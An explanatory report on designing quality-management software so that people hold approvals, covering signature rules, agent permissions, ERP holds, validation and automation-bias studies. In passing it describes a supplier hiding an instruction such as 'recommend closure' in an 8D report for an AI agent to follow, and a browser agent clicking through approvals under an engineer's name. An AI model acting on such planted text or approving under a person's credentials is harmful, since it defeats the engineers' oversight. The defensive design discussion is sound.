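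## How software holds a decision for a person

A company can require in its manual that only an authorized engineer accept a root cause, but the rule has little effect if anyone with a login can close the corrective-action record. Quality software can enforce the rule by treating each record as a state machine, which is always in one of a fixed list of states and can move between them only in certain ways.

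### The states of a corrective-action record

The infusion-pump maker could use the design below for its record of the worn boring tool. No regulation prescribes this design, and it requires more signatures than ISO 13485 does.

| Move | Conditions | Who may trigger it | What the system writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → draft | A nonconformity exists to link to | An employee, an AI agent or an automatic trigger | Record number, source and time |
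| Draft → evidence complete | The file contains the tool log, bore measurements and on-off test results | The author | A list of the attachments and their versions |
| Evidence complete → awaiting approval | An approver with the right scope is available | The author | The frozen version, the approver's name and a due date |
| Awaiting approval → approved | Every check in the pseudocode below passes | An authorized approver who did not write the record | Signature, reason and version |
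| Awaiting approval → rejected | The same checks pass | The same approver | Signature and reason, which stay visible in later versions |
| Rejected → draft | None | The author | A new version number, linked to the rejected one |
| Approved → implemented | The new tool limit is in the machine program and the work instruction | The manager of the process | The date and both revision numbers |
| Implemented → effectiveness verified | The planned measurements meet the criterion set in advance | A quality engineer who did not make the change | Results, criterion and signature |
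| Implemented → draft | The measurements fail the criterion | The software, automatically | The failed result |
| Effectiveness verified → closed | No linked hold or disposition is still open | The quality manager | Signature and date |

An "evidence complete" status means only that the required records are present, for example that the file contains a tool log covering lots 5 to 8. The approving engineer still has to judge whether the log supports a worn tool as the cause. The software should also collect separate signatures for the cause and the action, so that the engineer can accept the worn tool as the cause but send back a proposed tool limit that looks too weak.

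If a record passes its due date, the software should send it to a second approver or a manager, and never approve it just because nobody answered. Urgent work doesn't require letting a corrective action skip approval and move straight from "draft" to "implemented", because the supplier can fit a new tool today as a correction under the nonconformity record while the corrective action waits for its approver.

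### One approval, step by step

```
decide(record, version, user, decision):     # approve or reject
    refuse if user is not a person's own account
    refuse if record.state is not "awaiting approval"
    refuse if user lacks the role "root-cause approver"
    refuse if the part or site is outside user's scope
    refuse if user's training has expired
    refuse if user is among the version's authors

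    show the full text, the evidence, the changes since
        the last version, and any earlier refusals
    reason = ask "Which evidence supports your decision?"
    refuse if reason is empty

    refuse if user fails to re-enter ID and password
    refuse if fingerprint(record now) differs from
        fingerprint(version shown)

    in a single step:
        store name, time, meaning, reason and fingerprint
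        lock the version
        set record.state to the decision
        add an entry to the audit trail
```

These checks have to run on the server. Hiding the "approve" button from unauthorized users isn't enough, because another program can send the same request without using the screen.

AI complicates the check on authorship. If an engineer tells an agent to draft an assessment and then approves the draft, the software may list the agent as the author and the engineer as an independent approver. The list of authors should therefore include whoever gave the agent the task.

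Approvers should write the reason in their own words. From an entry such as "Bores recovered in lot 9 with a new tool", a later reader can learn what the engineer relied on, whereas a menu option such as "evidence reviewed" will read the same for every decision. Software can check little more than whether the field has been filled in.

The record's fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that the software calculates from the record's contents. Changing a single character produces a different code. Just before signing, the software compares the current fingerprint with the one from when the approver opened the record, which catches any change made while the approver was reading. The software must then save the approval and the signature together or save neither, since a crash halfway through could otherwise leave an approved record with no signature.

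### Why a later edit must void the approval

Suppose the engineer approves a limit of 800 bores per tool, with new tools set to cut 0.003 mm larger. On the earlier estimates, under 0.001% of bores would be undersized. A week later, somebody who wants to save on tools changes the limit to 1,600. The share of undersized bores rises more than a hundredfold, to about 0.1%, and the engineer's signature is now attached to a limit the engineer never saw.

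FAA's *Electronic Signatures, Electronic Recordkeeping, and Electronic Manuals*, a December 2024 guidance document for airlines, repair stations and others, gives the clearest official statement of the remedy. Under this guidance, users should not be able to edit a document after signing it, and any entry that supersedes the signed one should invalidate the signature. LogTen's *Is the Signature Feature Compliant with FAA Advisory Circular 120-78?*, a help page for pilot logbook software, describes a simple version in which signing locks the entry and unlocking it deletes the signature.

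When someone revises a signed record, the software should mark the old signature as void, keep it with the version it covered, and return the new version to draft. Deleting the old signature would be wrong for a device maker, because FDA's rules don't allow a change to obscure earlier information.

Exempting typing errors would require somebody to decide which edits count as typing errors, and the change from 800 to 1,600 could pass as one because it affects only one field. A comment log outside the signed content works better, because people can add notes there without altering the text. Attachments should be part of the signed content. If the report only links to a spreadsheet on a shared drive, anyone with access to the drive can change the bore measurements without touching the record.

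Voiding an approval should stop the record from advancing, but it should not undo a step already taken. If the 800-bore limit is in effect, removing it would let the machine make undersized bores again. The software should alert the approver and the process manager, and leave the machine's settings unchanged until they decide.

### What Part 11 requires

The eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (21 CFR Part 11, 1997) sets the conditions under which FDA treats an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one. Other rules, including FDA's reading of "approved" in ISO 13485, or the company's own procedures determine which records need a signature. Part 11 covers any electronic record that FDA's regulations require, so a corrective-action record needs an audit trail even at steps where no rule calls for a signature.

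Each signature belongs to one person. The company must verify that person's identity before issuing the signature and may never reassign it. A signed record must show, on screen and in any printout, the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means. In the pseudocode, the stored fingerprint provides that link.

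The regulation also requires the system to check that users have the authority to sign or alter a record. Where appropriate, the system must enforce the permitted sequence of steps, which is the closest the regulation comes to requiring a state machine. It must also keep a computer-generated audit trail of when users create, change or delete anything. The company needs written policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their signatures.

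Under Part 11, signing takes at least two components, such as a user ID and a password, unless the system uses biometrics. Only the first signing in a continuous session needs all of them. An engineer can therefore sign 40 reports in a row by entering a user ID once and a password 40 times, and still comply. The regulation helps establish who signed which version, but not whether the signer read it.

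### Why an AI agent cannot sign

An AI agent usually connects to quality software through a service account, a login that belongs to a program. The account has an ID and a secret key, so the agent could use it to fill in a signature block with a name, a time and a meaning. That would not be an electronic signature under Part 11, which defines one as a mark that an individual adopts as the binding equivalent of "the individual's handwritten signature", because a program has no handwritten signature.

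Part 11's wording suggests that a software agent cannot sign on a company's behalf, even though a company is a legal person. The eCFR text uses "persons" for the companies that run the systems and "individual" for whoever signs. Its requirements to verify an individual's identity and hold individuals accountable would also make little sense for a program.

The engineer could instead lend the agent a login, but that would break Part 11's requirement that only the "genuine owners" use their signatures. Part 11 also requires that misusing somebody's signature take at least two people working together. If one administrator can start the agent, that person could misuse the engineer's signature without anyone's help.

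A subtler workaround is a standing instruction, such as "sign for me whenever the model's score is above 95". The definition includes a mark "authorized by an individual", but that wording refers to adopting a mark as one's own signature, and the rule on genuine owners still applies. Where no rule requires an approval, the engineer can sign the closing rule instead. The software then writes "closed under rule 12" on each record and links to the signed rule, so readers won't mistake the closure for a personal review.

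An agent that operates a web browser may be able to click through an engineer's remaining approvals under the engineer's name if the engineer has already signed once in the session and the browser fills in the password automatically. Nothing in the audit trail would look unusual. Re-authentication should therefore use something the agent cannot reach, such as a fingerprint reader or a security key that the engineer has to touch.

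### What an agent's account may do

An agent can safely have four permissions: to read records, draft text, propose a move and place a hold. Each needs limits.

The agent should be able to read only the records its task needs, and the log should list the records it opened so that a reviewer can trace a claim to its source. A supplier could hide an instruction in an 8D report, such as "recommend closure", and a language model might follow it. If the agent can only propose actions, the result is a bad recommendation, which is much less harmful than a wrongly closed record.

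The software should label AI-drafted text and record which model and version produced it. This is harder when people use AI outside the quality system. Pharmaceutical Online's *Your Quality Team Is Already Using AI To Draft Compliance Documents* describes quality staff who draft deviation reports with unvalidated general-purpose AI, and identifies this undocumented step as the main gap. If an engineer pastes such a draft into the record, the audit trail shows the engineer as its sole author.

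Placing a hold is the only change to the factory that the agent may make on its own. The agent's account should not have permission to lift holds, approve or delete records, change acceptance limits, or edit anyone's role, including its own.

Deciding that nobody needs to look at a record is also a decision, but it is easy to overlook because it leaves no signature. Kayla Britt's November 2026 column in Med Device Online, *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, gives the example of an AI agent that reviews production records and sends only the exceptions to quality staff. The agent checks one result against a document that is current and approved but covers a different strength of the product. The result falls within the limit for that other strength, so the record never reaches a person.

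The company can look for such errors by having people review a random sample of the records the agent did not send. If 2% of those records should have gone to quality staff, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The agent also needs a way to report that it could not do the check. *LOGIC* (2026), a benchmark for AI analysis of design changes in aircraft electrical systems, separates three outcomes: the model's answer is usable and goes forward for review, the method declines to answer, or the software rejects an invalid answer. Neither of the last two may be reported as "no impact", because a reader would assume that someone had traced the consequences. Similarly, an agent that cannot open the tool log should leave the record in draft and state the reason, instead of writing "no related lots found".

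### Aircraft and cars

Part 11 doesn't apply to the aircraft fuel pump or the car's coolant pump. The FAA guidance on electronic signatures has similar elements, including a signature that is unique to the signer and under the signer's sole control. It goes further than Part 11 in that the signature should apply only to what the signer is able to review. On that principle, an engineer who could open only an AI-written summary would have signed only the summary. However, a note in the guidance excludes production and design approvals, so a manufacturer can use its ideas but can't cite it as the rule for its own records. AS9100D is much less detailed, requiring companies to define how they protect electronic records from loss and unauthorized changes.

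European aviation authorities pay closer attention to the signature on a release certificate, known as Form 1. Under guidance from the British regulator, the CAA, a manufacturer should document its electronic signature procedure and submit it to the authority. The system should give each member of the certifying staff secure access and be able to show that a certificate is authentic. Sunnerstam's *Digital Form 1 för tillverkningsorganisationer* reports that in Sweden the manufacturer applies for a significant change to its quality system, and the authority assesses the written procedure, risk analysis and archiving before approving the change.

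EU law also grades electronic signatures. A presentation by IAQG (2019) describes the simplest as any digital declaration of intent, such as a name under an email. An advanced signature uses a certificate that confirms the signer's identity. The highest grade, the qualified signature, has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. BDLI (2022), the German aerospace industry association, disputes that only a qualified signature can replace a handwritten one. It argues that a company has evaluated and authorized its employees, unlike unknown members of the public, so an approval in the company's own workflow can deserve more trust.

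This is a good argument inside a company, because a qualified signature proves who the engineer is but not that the engineer is authorized to accept fuel-pump housings. The argument is weaker for documents that leave the company, since a customer can't inspect the manufacturer's login records. A cryptographic signature is better for those documents. The signer's software creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has altered the document. Zamora's forgeries started from genuine certificates, so this kind of check could have exposed them if the issuers had signed digitally and the buyers had run the check.

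Under EU law, only a natural person can create an electronic signature. A company can have an electronic seal, which software can apply to show where a document came from and that nobody has changed it. The seal doesn't show that any engineer approved the contents.

The car industry has no comparable rule on quality records, and general commercial law is less strict. The US E-Sign Act recognizes contracts formed by "electronic agents" if their actions are legally attributable to the party they bind. An order for housings placed by the coolant-pump maker's software can therefore bind the company. Whether an agent's account may also close an 8D report depends on the company's procedure and the customer's requirements. A housing supplier that serves all three industries may find it simplest to use the Part 11 controls for all of them.

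### Connecting the record to the factory

A hold in the quality software does nothing by itself if the stockroom uses a different system. Most manufacturers run purchasing, inventory and shipping in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, so the quality record has to control what that system allows.

| Quality record | What the ERP system refuses | What removes the block |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier disapproved, or process outside the approved scope | To issue the purchase order | A signed change of status or scope |
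| Hold on lots 5 to 8 | To issue housings to the assembly line or move them out of the cage | A signed release for each lot |
| Open disposition on a housing | To print shipping documents for the pump that contains it | A signed disposition and, after rework, a passing measurement |

The control in the last row works only if the company has recorded which housing went into which pump. Without that record, the software can block a housing lot but not the finished pumps that contain those housings.

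Holds should also take effect immediately, even if less urgent data can wait for the next exchange between the two systems. If the systems exchange data every four hours and the assembly line uses 50 housings an hour, up to 200 housings from a held lot could reach the line before the ERP system receives the hold. At a 6% defect rate, about 12 of them would be undersized.

If the connection fails, the ERP system should block shipment rather than proceed as if no hold exists. This will sometimes delay good pumps, so the company needs a manual procedure in which an authorized person checks the quality record directly and signs the release.

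A lot can be on hold for more than one reason, such as undersized bores and a missing material certificate. If the ERP system stores "on hold" as a single yes or no, the person who receives the certificate may clear the field and release the undersized housings. The system should store each hold separately and release the lot only after someone has lifted them all. Approving the corrective action should not release any stock either, because a new tool limit doesn't change the housings already on hold.

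### Validating the software

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* explains how much testing the agency recommends to meet ISO 13485's validation requirement. The final version, dated February 3, 2026, replaces one issued in September 2025 and is not binding.

The manufacturer first identifies the intended use of each software function. It then asks whether a failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. If so, the function has a high process risk and needs more rigorous testing. The manufacturer then runs the tests and records the results, preferably using the system's own logs instead of screenshots.

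One of FDA's worked examples is software for managing nonconformities:

| Function | FDA's rating in the example | Reason | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a record and assigning an owner | Not high | Separate procedures already contain the product | Exploratory, without a script |
| Capturing an electronic signature | Not high | A failure would affect compliance but not safety | Realistic scenarios with users |
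| Asking whether shipped product needs a correction or removal | High | A failure could mean that nobody starts a necessary recall | A detailed script, with repeated runs |

The second rating may not suit another manufacturer's software. FDA's example covers a function that captures and stores a signature. In the pump maker's design, the signature also unlocks stock, so a fault that accepted an unauthorized signature could put an undersized housing into an infusion pump. The pump maker's signature function therefore has a high process risk unless a later inspection would catch the housing.

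FDA makes a similar distinction for an ERP system that orders and delivers materials to production. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, a mix-up should not compromise safety, and the risk is intermediate. If the software also does the checking, the risk is high. Removing a person from a process therefore means the software needs more testing, and the company should include the cost of that testing when it estimates the savings.

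The guidance covers AI tools, but none of its four worked examples is one. It lists routing corrective actions as generally not high risk, and judging a product or process with little or no human review as generally high risk. Britt's agent does both, judging whether each result is acceptable before routing the record, so the high-risk category should determine how the company tests it.

Tests of a checkpoint should concentrate on what it must refuse. In another example, FDA suggests trying to break a training-records system, for instance by attempting to delete its audit trail. For the approval above, testers could try to:

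- approve their own report, or one for a part outside their scope
- approve with expired training
- send an approval from the agent's account without using the screen
- change an attached spreadsheet after the signature
- ship a held lot while the connection to the ERP system is down.

These tests have the same correct result every time, even if a language model drafted the report, because fixed code enforces the checkpoint. The company should test the quality of the model's drafts separately, and again whenever the model changes.

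### AI in quality work in 2025 and 2026

Good accounts of AI in working quality systems are scarce. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 35% of drug companies are piloting or deploying AI to monitor their processes, but the figure relies on industry reports and doesn't separate pilots from routine use. Other publications describe plans. For example, *Proactive and Semi-autonomous Agentic Quality Management Framework* (Singh, 2025) proposes agents that run quality workflows continually and leave final approval to a human, but it reports no results.

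*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful account because it describes a company trying the technology on its own failures. Westermo, a Swedish maker of industrial network equipment, tests its products every night, and its engineers search several sources by hand to find out why a test failed. The researchers gave language models access to the test data and logs to write root-cause reports, and compared a single agent with a coordinated group of agents on two real failures.

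Westermo's practitioners rated the reports for correctness, reasoning, realistic fixes, clarity, usefulness and trust. Neither arrangement was consistently better, but the single agent was faster and cheaper. The practitioners were judging whether an explanation was good enough to use, not whether to release a product or close a corrective action. The trial covered only two failures, too few to establish how often the models are right, and the correctness ratings show only how correct the reports seemed to the practitioners. Software tests are easy to repeat, though, so an engineer can often check a suggested cause the same day.

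*Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads* (2026) describes software that combines data from 11 manufacturing systems and searches it for patterns that may call for action, such as changing an alarm or shutting down a process. A reviewer approves, rejects or defers each finding, and the software stores the decision with an audit trail. Approving a finding also means accepting its recommendations.

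The server requires written notes for a rejection, which the developers intend as a guard against dismissing inconvenient findings. But if approving takes only one click, a reviewer with a long queue has a reason to approve instead of writing notes. For a finding that could change an alarm, the software should require a reason for either decision. The design also treats "deferred" as a final state, even though it means the finding is valid and needs more data. In a corrective-action system, a deferred record should keep an owner and a date, or a valid finding could stay deferred indefinitely.

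FDA found that Purolea had failed to review its AI-written documents. A state machine could have kept those documents in draft until somebody signed them, but the signer would still have needed to know the rules to notice that process validation was missing.

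## How well human approval catches errors

Quality software can hold a corrective action until an engineer signs it. This stops a bad decision only if someone creates a record for it to hold and the engineer examines that record. At Boeing in September 2023, nobody created the record. Experiments with doctors, law students and factory workers show how often people also approve wrong answers shown on their screens.

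### The door plug that nobody inspected

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as the airplane climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The four bolts that should have kept the plug from sliding upward were already missing when Boeing delivered the airplane, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

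The trouble began with five faulty rivets beside the plug. On September 6, 2023, a mechanic and a quality inspector, both contractors for the fuselage maker Spirit AeroSystems, signed off on the rivets as replaced. Boeing's quality staff checked the rivets against the record the same day and found them "just painted over". The mechanic had confused the airplane with another one, and the inspector's approval did not catch the mistake.

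To replace the rivets, mechanics had to open the plug, which meant removing its four bolts. Boeing's procedure required a removal record for this. The record cancels the earlier acceptance of the installation, lists the steps to restore it, and names the signoffs each step needs, ending with one from quality assurance. On September 17, someone noted in Boeing's internal tracker that the removal record had to be written first.

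Nobody did. Someone had opened the plug by the next morning, when the most experienced member of the door team was on leave, and someone closed it on the evening of September 19, when no door team members were on duty. The NTSB could not establish who opened or closed it.

Without a removal record, Boeing's software had nothing to put on hold, and no inspector knew the plug needed inspection. A photograph that employees exchanged at about 6:39 that evening shows the closed plug with no hardware in the three visible bolt positions. The next day a quality inspector gave the final signoff on the job that included the rivets. The signoff was accurate about the rivets, but the inspector told investigators that it involved checking that the listed steps had signatures, not looking at the airplane.

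Boeing's instruction on removal records was more than 50 pages long, and more of those pages covered exceptions than explained when a record was required. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times since 2013, and it was involved in 16 regulatory compliance cases between 2018 and 2023. The FAA accepted each corrective action in the decade before the accident, but removals continued to go unrecorded.

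Since the accident, Boeing has let only specially trained employees start a removal record. That should improve the records, but a mechanic in a hurry who can't find a trained colleague could be more likely to remove a part without a record. The physical changes that Boeing and Spirit have designed look more promising. Devices would prevent anyone from fitting the sidewall panel unless the plug is secure, and lanyards would leave removed bolts hanging in plain view. Certification work was still under way in May 2025.

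Software could also look for work that has no record. At 7:00 a.m. on September 18, the tracker showed that a mechanic was opening the door. A program that compared tracker entries with removal records could have flagged the missing record that morning, and a language model is well suited to reading such informal messages. Checking a false alarm would have taken only a short walk to the airplane.

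### Reviewing an answer that is already on the screen

When a record does reach an approver, the main danger is automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information. People may accept wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

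In one study, an AI alone was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another task from that study, classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

Those experiments predate today's language models. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes newer medical evidence, in which doctors with a language model also usually outperform doctors without one, though the gains vary widely and unfavorable results may have gone unpublished. The average gain is a poor measure of how well human approval catches errors, because that depends on how people do on the cases the model gets wrong.

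*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes the best manufacturing experiment, run at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in 2021. Workers judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, spending about ten seconds on each. All the workers saw an AI quality score, and one of two randomly assigned groups also saw a heatmap of the areas the AI flagged as possibly defective.

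Workers who saw only the AI's score reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bad boards rejected and the share of good boards passed) of 88.6%. Those who also saw a heatmap showing where to look reached 96.3%. The AI alone reached 95.6%, so workers made the inspection worse when they had only the score, but did about as well as the AI or slightly better when they also had the heatmap.

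A heatmap helps because a reviewer can check it quickly. An AI-drafted root cause is harder to check, and published trials of quality engineers reviewing such drafts are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from medicine and law.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others across all six cases, so the gap on the three affected cases was probably larger.

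Estimates of how many errors reviewers catch vary widely. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the faulty drafts among AI-written replies to patients. *For the record*, a review of dictation software, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in machine-made notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Garbled words are easy to see, but the review warns that omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. An 8D draft that leaves out an affected lot contains an error of omission.

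Citations do not reliably help people catch an AI's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, then answered again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases where the sources seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 where they did not.

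The numbers are small, and doctors who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Still, the pattern suggests that linking every claim in an AI-written 8D report to a record may not be enough to make the report safe. A link to the tool log shows only that the log exists, so the engineer still has to open it and consider whether it would look any different if the operator had entered a wrong setting.

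The legal evidence is more encouraging. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave law students debt-collection files to check against seven legal requirements. Students given AI recommendations with citations were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. Their task was more like checking whether an 8D file contains the required evidence than deciding whether a worn tool caused the small bores.

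None of these results transfers directly to a factory. An engineer can test a suggested cause on scrap metal, which a doctor reading a written case cannot do. On the other hand, half the advice in the Pakistani trial's treatment group was wrong, and a reviewer who sees only one bad draft in 20 probably pays less attention. Real users may also ignore the AI altogether. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, which followed 100 clinicians at work, they started from a blank reply 42% of the time. A factory approver who can only approve or reject a draft cannot write a new one instead.

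### Time per record

Court attorneys in Los Angeles have an average of four minutes to check each debt-collection case, with a file of about 55 pages, against more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% should have led to a smaller award. Their research assistants needed 14 minutes a case. The audit doesn't prove that haste caused the errors, since it has no comparison group of unhurried attorneys, but four minutes seems too short to read 55 pages.

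An experiment with pathology experts suggests that time pressure affects the size of errors more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the experts estimated the share of tumor cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25%. That rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but estimates were further off under pressure. The study was too small for more than descriptive statistics.

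Extra work can also discourage people from finding errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. When they had to correct each error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. An approval form that requires notes only for rejections could have the same effect.

### Two hundred drafts a week

Suppose an AI agent at the pump maker drafts 200 quality records a week and 5% of them, or ten, are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong drafts approves the other five each week, or about 250 in a 50-week year.

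| Arrangement | Wrong drafts | Caught | Wrong drafts that get through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Review all 200, catch half | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Better model: 2% wrong | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Better reviewer: catches 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Both improvements | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Review the 60 riskiest, which contain 8 wrong drafts, and catch 80% | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Review 60 at random, which contain 3 wrong drafts, and catch 80% | 10 | 2.4 | 7.6 |

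The table shows equal results for a better model and a better reviewer, but the better model's row is optimistic. A better model tends to eliminate the obvious mistakes, leaving those that are harder to catch, and reviewers may relax as errors become rarer. If reviewers catch only one of the four remaining errors, three get through.

Reviewing fewer records can catch more errors because reviewers can spend a full 35 minutes on each of 60 records instead of about ten minutes on each of 200. But if they catch 80% of the wrong drafts they review, the 60 records must include at least seven of the ten wrong drafts to improve on reviewing all 200 briefly. A company should therefore measure how well its risk ranking identifies wrong drafts before it stops reviewing the other 140.

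A manager can't tell from the rejection rate how well the checkpoint works. Five rejections a week could mean that the reviewer caught all five of the model's errors, or only five of 50.

### Testing the remedies

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found this reduces over-reliance, but newer evidence is less clear. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested both orders with 70 American doctors. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

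That AI averaged 87% alone, so doctors who relied on it usually improved. The trial provides less evidence about the cases where the AI was wrong, which are the ones a checkpoint is meant to catch. In the dermatology study, all the doctors committed to an answer first, but they still gave up a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's assessment influenced the AI's. When the AI saw the doctor's assessment before giving its own, its supposedly independent list included all of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. A company that wants two independent opinions on a root cause should therefore save both before either party sees the other's. Assessing the case before seeing the AI's answer took the doctors about a minute longer, which seems worthwhile for a fuel pump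 disposition but perhaps not for a mislabeled carton.

The best way for a company to find out how good its reviewers are is to plant errors, like the undersized housings mixed into a sort. Each week it slips a few wrong drafts into the queue and counts how many the reviewers reject. This solves the problem with the rejection rate, but slowly. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%, but planting 100 errors at four a week takes 25 weeks.

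Planted errors may also train reviewers if they learn the answer straight away. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants whether their answers were right. When people received AI explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero. No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

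Reviewers wait weeks to find out whether they judged a root cause correctly, if they find out at all, so a planted error may be the only quick feedback they get. The company should base the planted drafts on real mistakes, such as the report that blamed an operator for a worn tool, because obvious errors would make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. It should also count the good drafts that reviewers reject. The software must not release stock if someone approves a planted record.

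Requiring a written reason has less direct evidence behind it, but the experiment on corrections supports asking for one with approvals as well as rejections. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a workplace experiment, found that workers gained less from AI advice when others could see how much they relied on it. A field labelled "Did you follow the AI?" might therefore lead some engineers to reject good advice to look independent. Asking which evidence supports the decision avoids that problem.

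A second reviewer who independently catches half of what the first one missed would cut the five bad approvals to 2.5. But two people with similar training who read the same persuasive draft are unlikely to judge it independently. If the second reviewer catches only one of the five, four still get through, and the company has doubled its review hours. A second signature can add little, as when the contract mechanic and the inspector both signed for rivets that had not been replaced.

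The second opinion will be more useful if it comes from a different kind of reviewer. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that combined human and AI answers were more accurate than either alone because the two make different mistakes. Other AI models can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI received ChatGPT advice that was wrong in three of six cases. Those who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, averaged from three other models, scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

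Sending only doubtful cases to people creates a further difficulty, because AI help is least reliable in those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points where the model was right, but produced no significant gain where it was wrong. In a related study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people only search results neither misled nor helped them. For the riskiest 60 records, the pump maker could reasonably accept less help from the AI in return for a lower risk of misleading the engineer, by showing the engineer the bore measurements and tool log before the draft conclusion.

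The 140 records that skip review each week still need sampling to reveal when the ranking has stopped working. Suppose a reviewer checks a random sample of 20 each week and catches 80% of the errors in it. If the number of wrong drafts among the 140 rises from two a week to seven, the reviewer would find about three errors over four weeks instead of about one. Sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors, because when only two of the 140 drafts are wrong, a sample of 20 will usually contain neither. The 20 extra reviews add nearly 12 hours of work a week.

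### When the software is more accurate than the reviewer

Requiring human approval may do harm if the software makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it. The meta-analysis and the results from the Siemens group that saw only a score support this. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' scores, although the model alone scored far higher than they did. A manager who requires human approval under those conditions is accepting extra errors, which in an infusion pump factory can reach patients.

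This is a strong argument against letting people freely overrule good software, but a weaker one against human approval itself, because in most of these experiments the person's answer replaced the AI's. A factory can instead require both to agree before it releases anything. The Siemens AI alone missed 2 of the 28 defective boards. If a board had to pass both the AI and a worker, at most those two could get through, however poor the worker's judgment. More good boards would be scrapped, however. The danger arises when a person can release a part that the software has held, so that decision deserves the most scrutiny.

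Accuracy on past cases is also weak evidence of how an AI will handle new kinds of failure. The Siemens result covers four types of circuit board and doesn't show how the AI would do on a fifth. Boeing's records show removals for only six door plugs between 2022 and September 2023, at a plant that built at least 30 airplanes a month. A model tested on a random sample of those airplanes could have scored 99% without handling any open plug correctly.

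People are not necessarily better at handling unfamiliar cases. None of the door team members on duty that morning had opened a plug before. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, recommends keeping people involved partly because they can cope with unusual cases, even though its human-AI teams typically did not beat the AI at identifying individual events. But people first have to recognize that a case is unusual. At the drug company whose AI tool graded every deviation at a packaging site medium or low, staff approved the grades one at a time, and nobody saw the fault until someone looked at the grades together.

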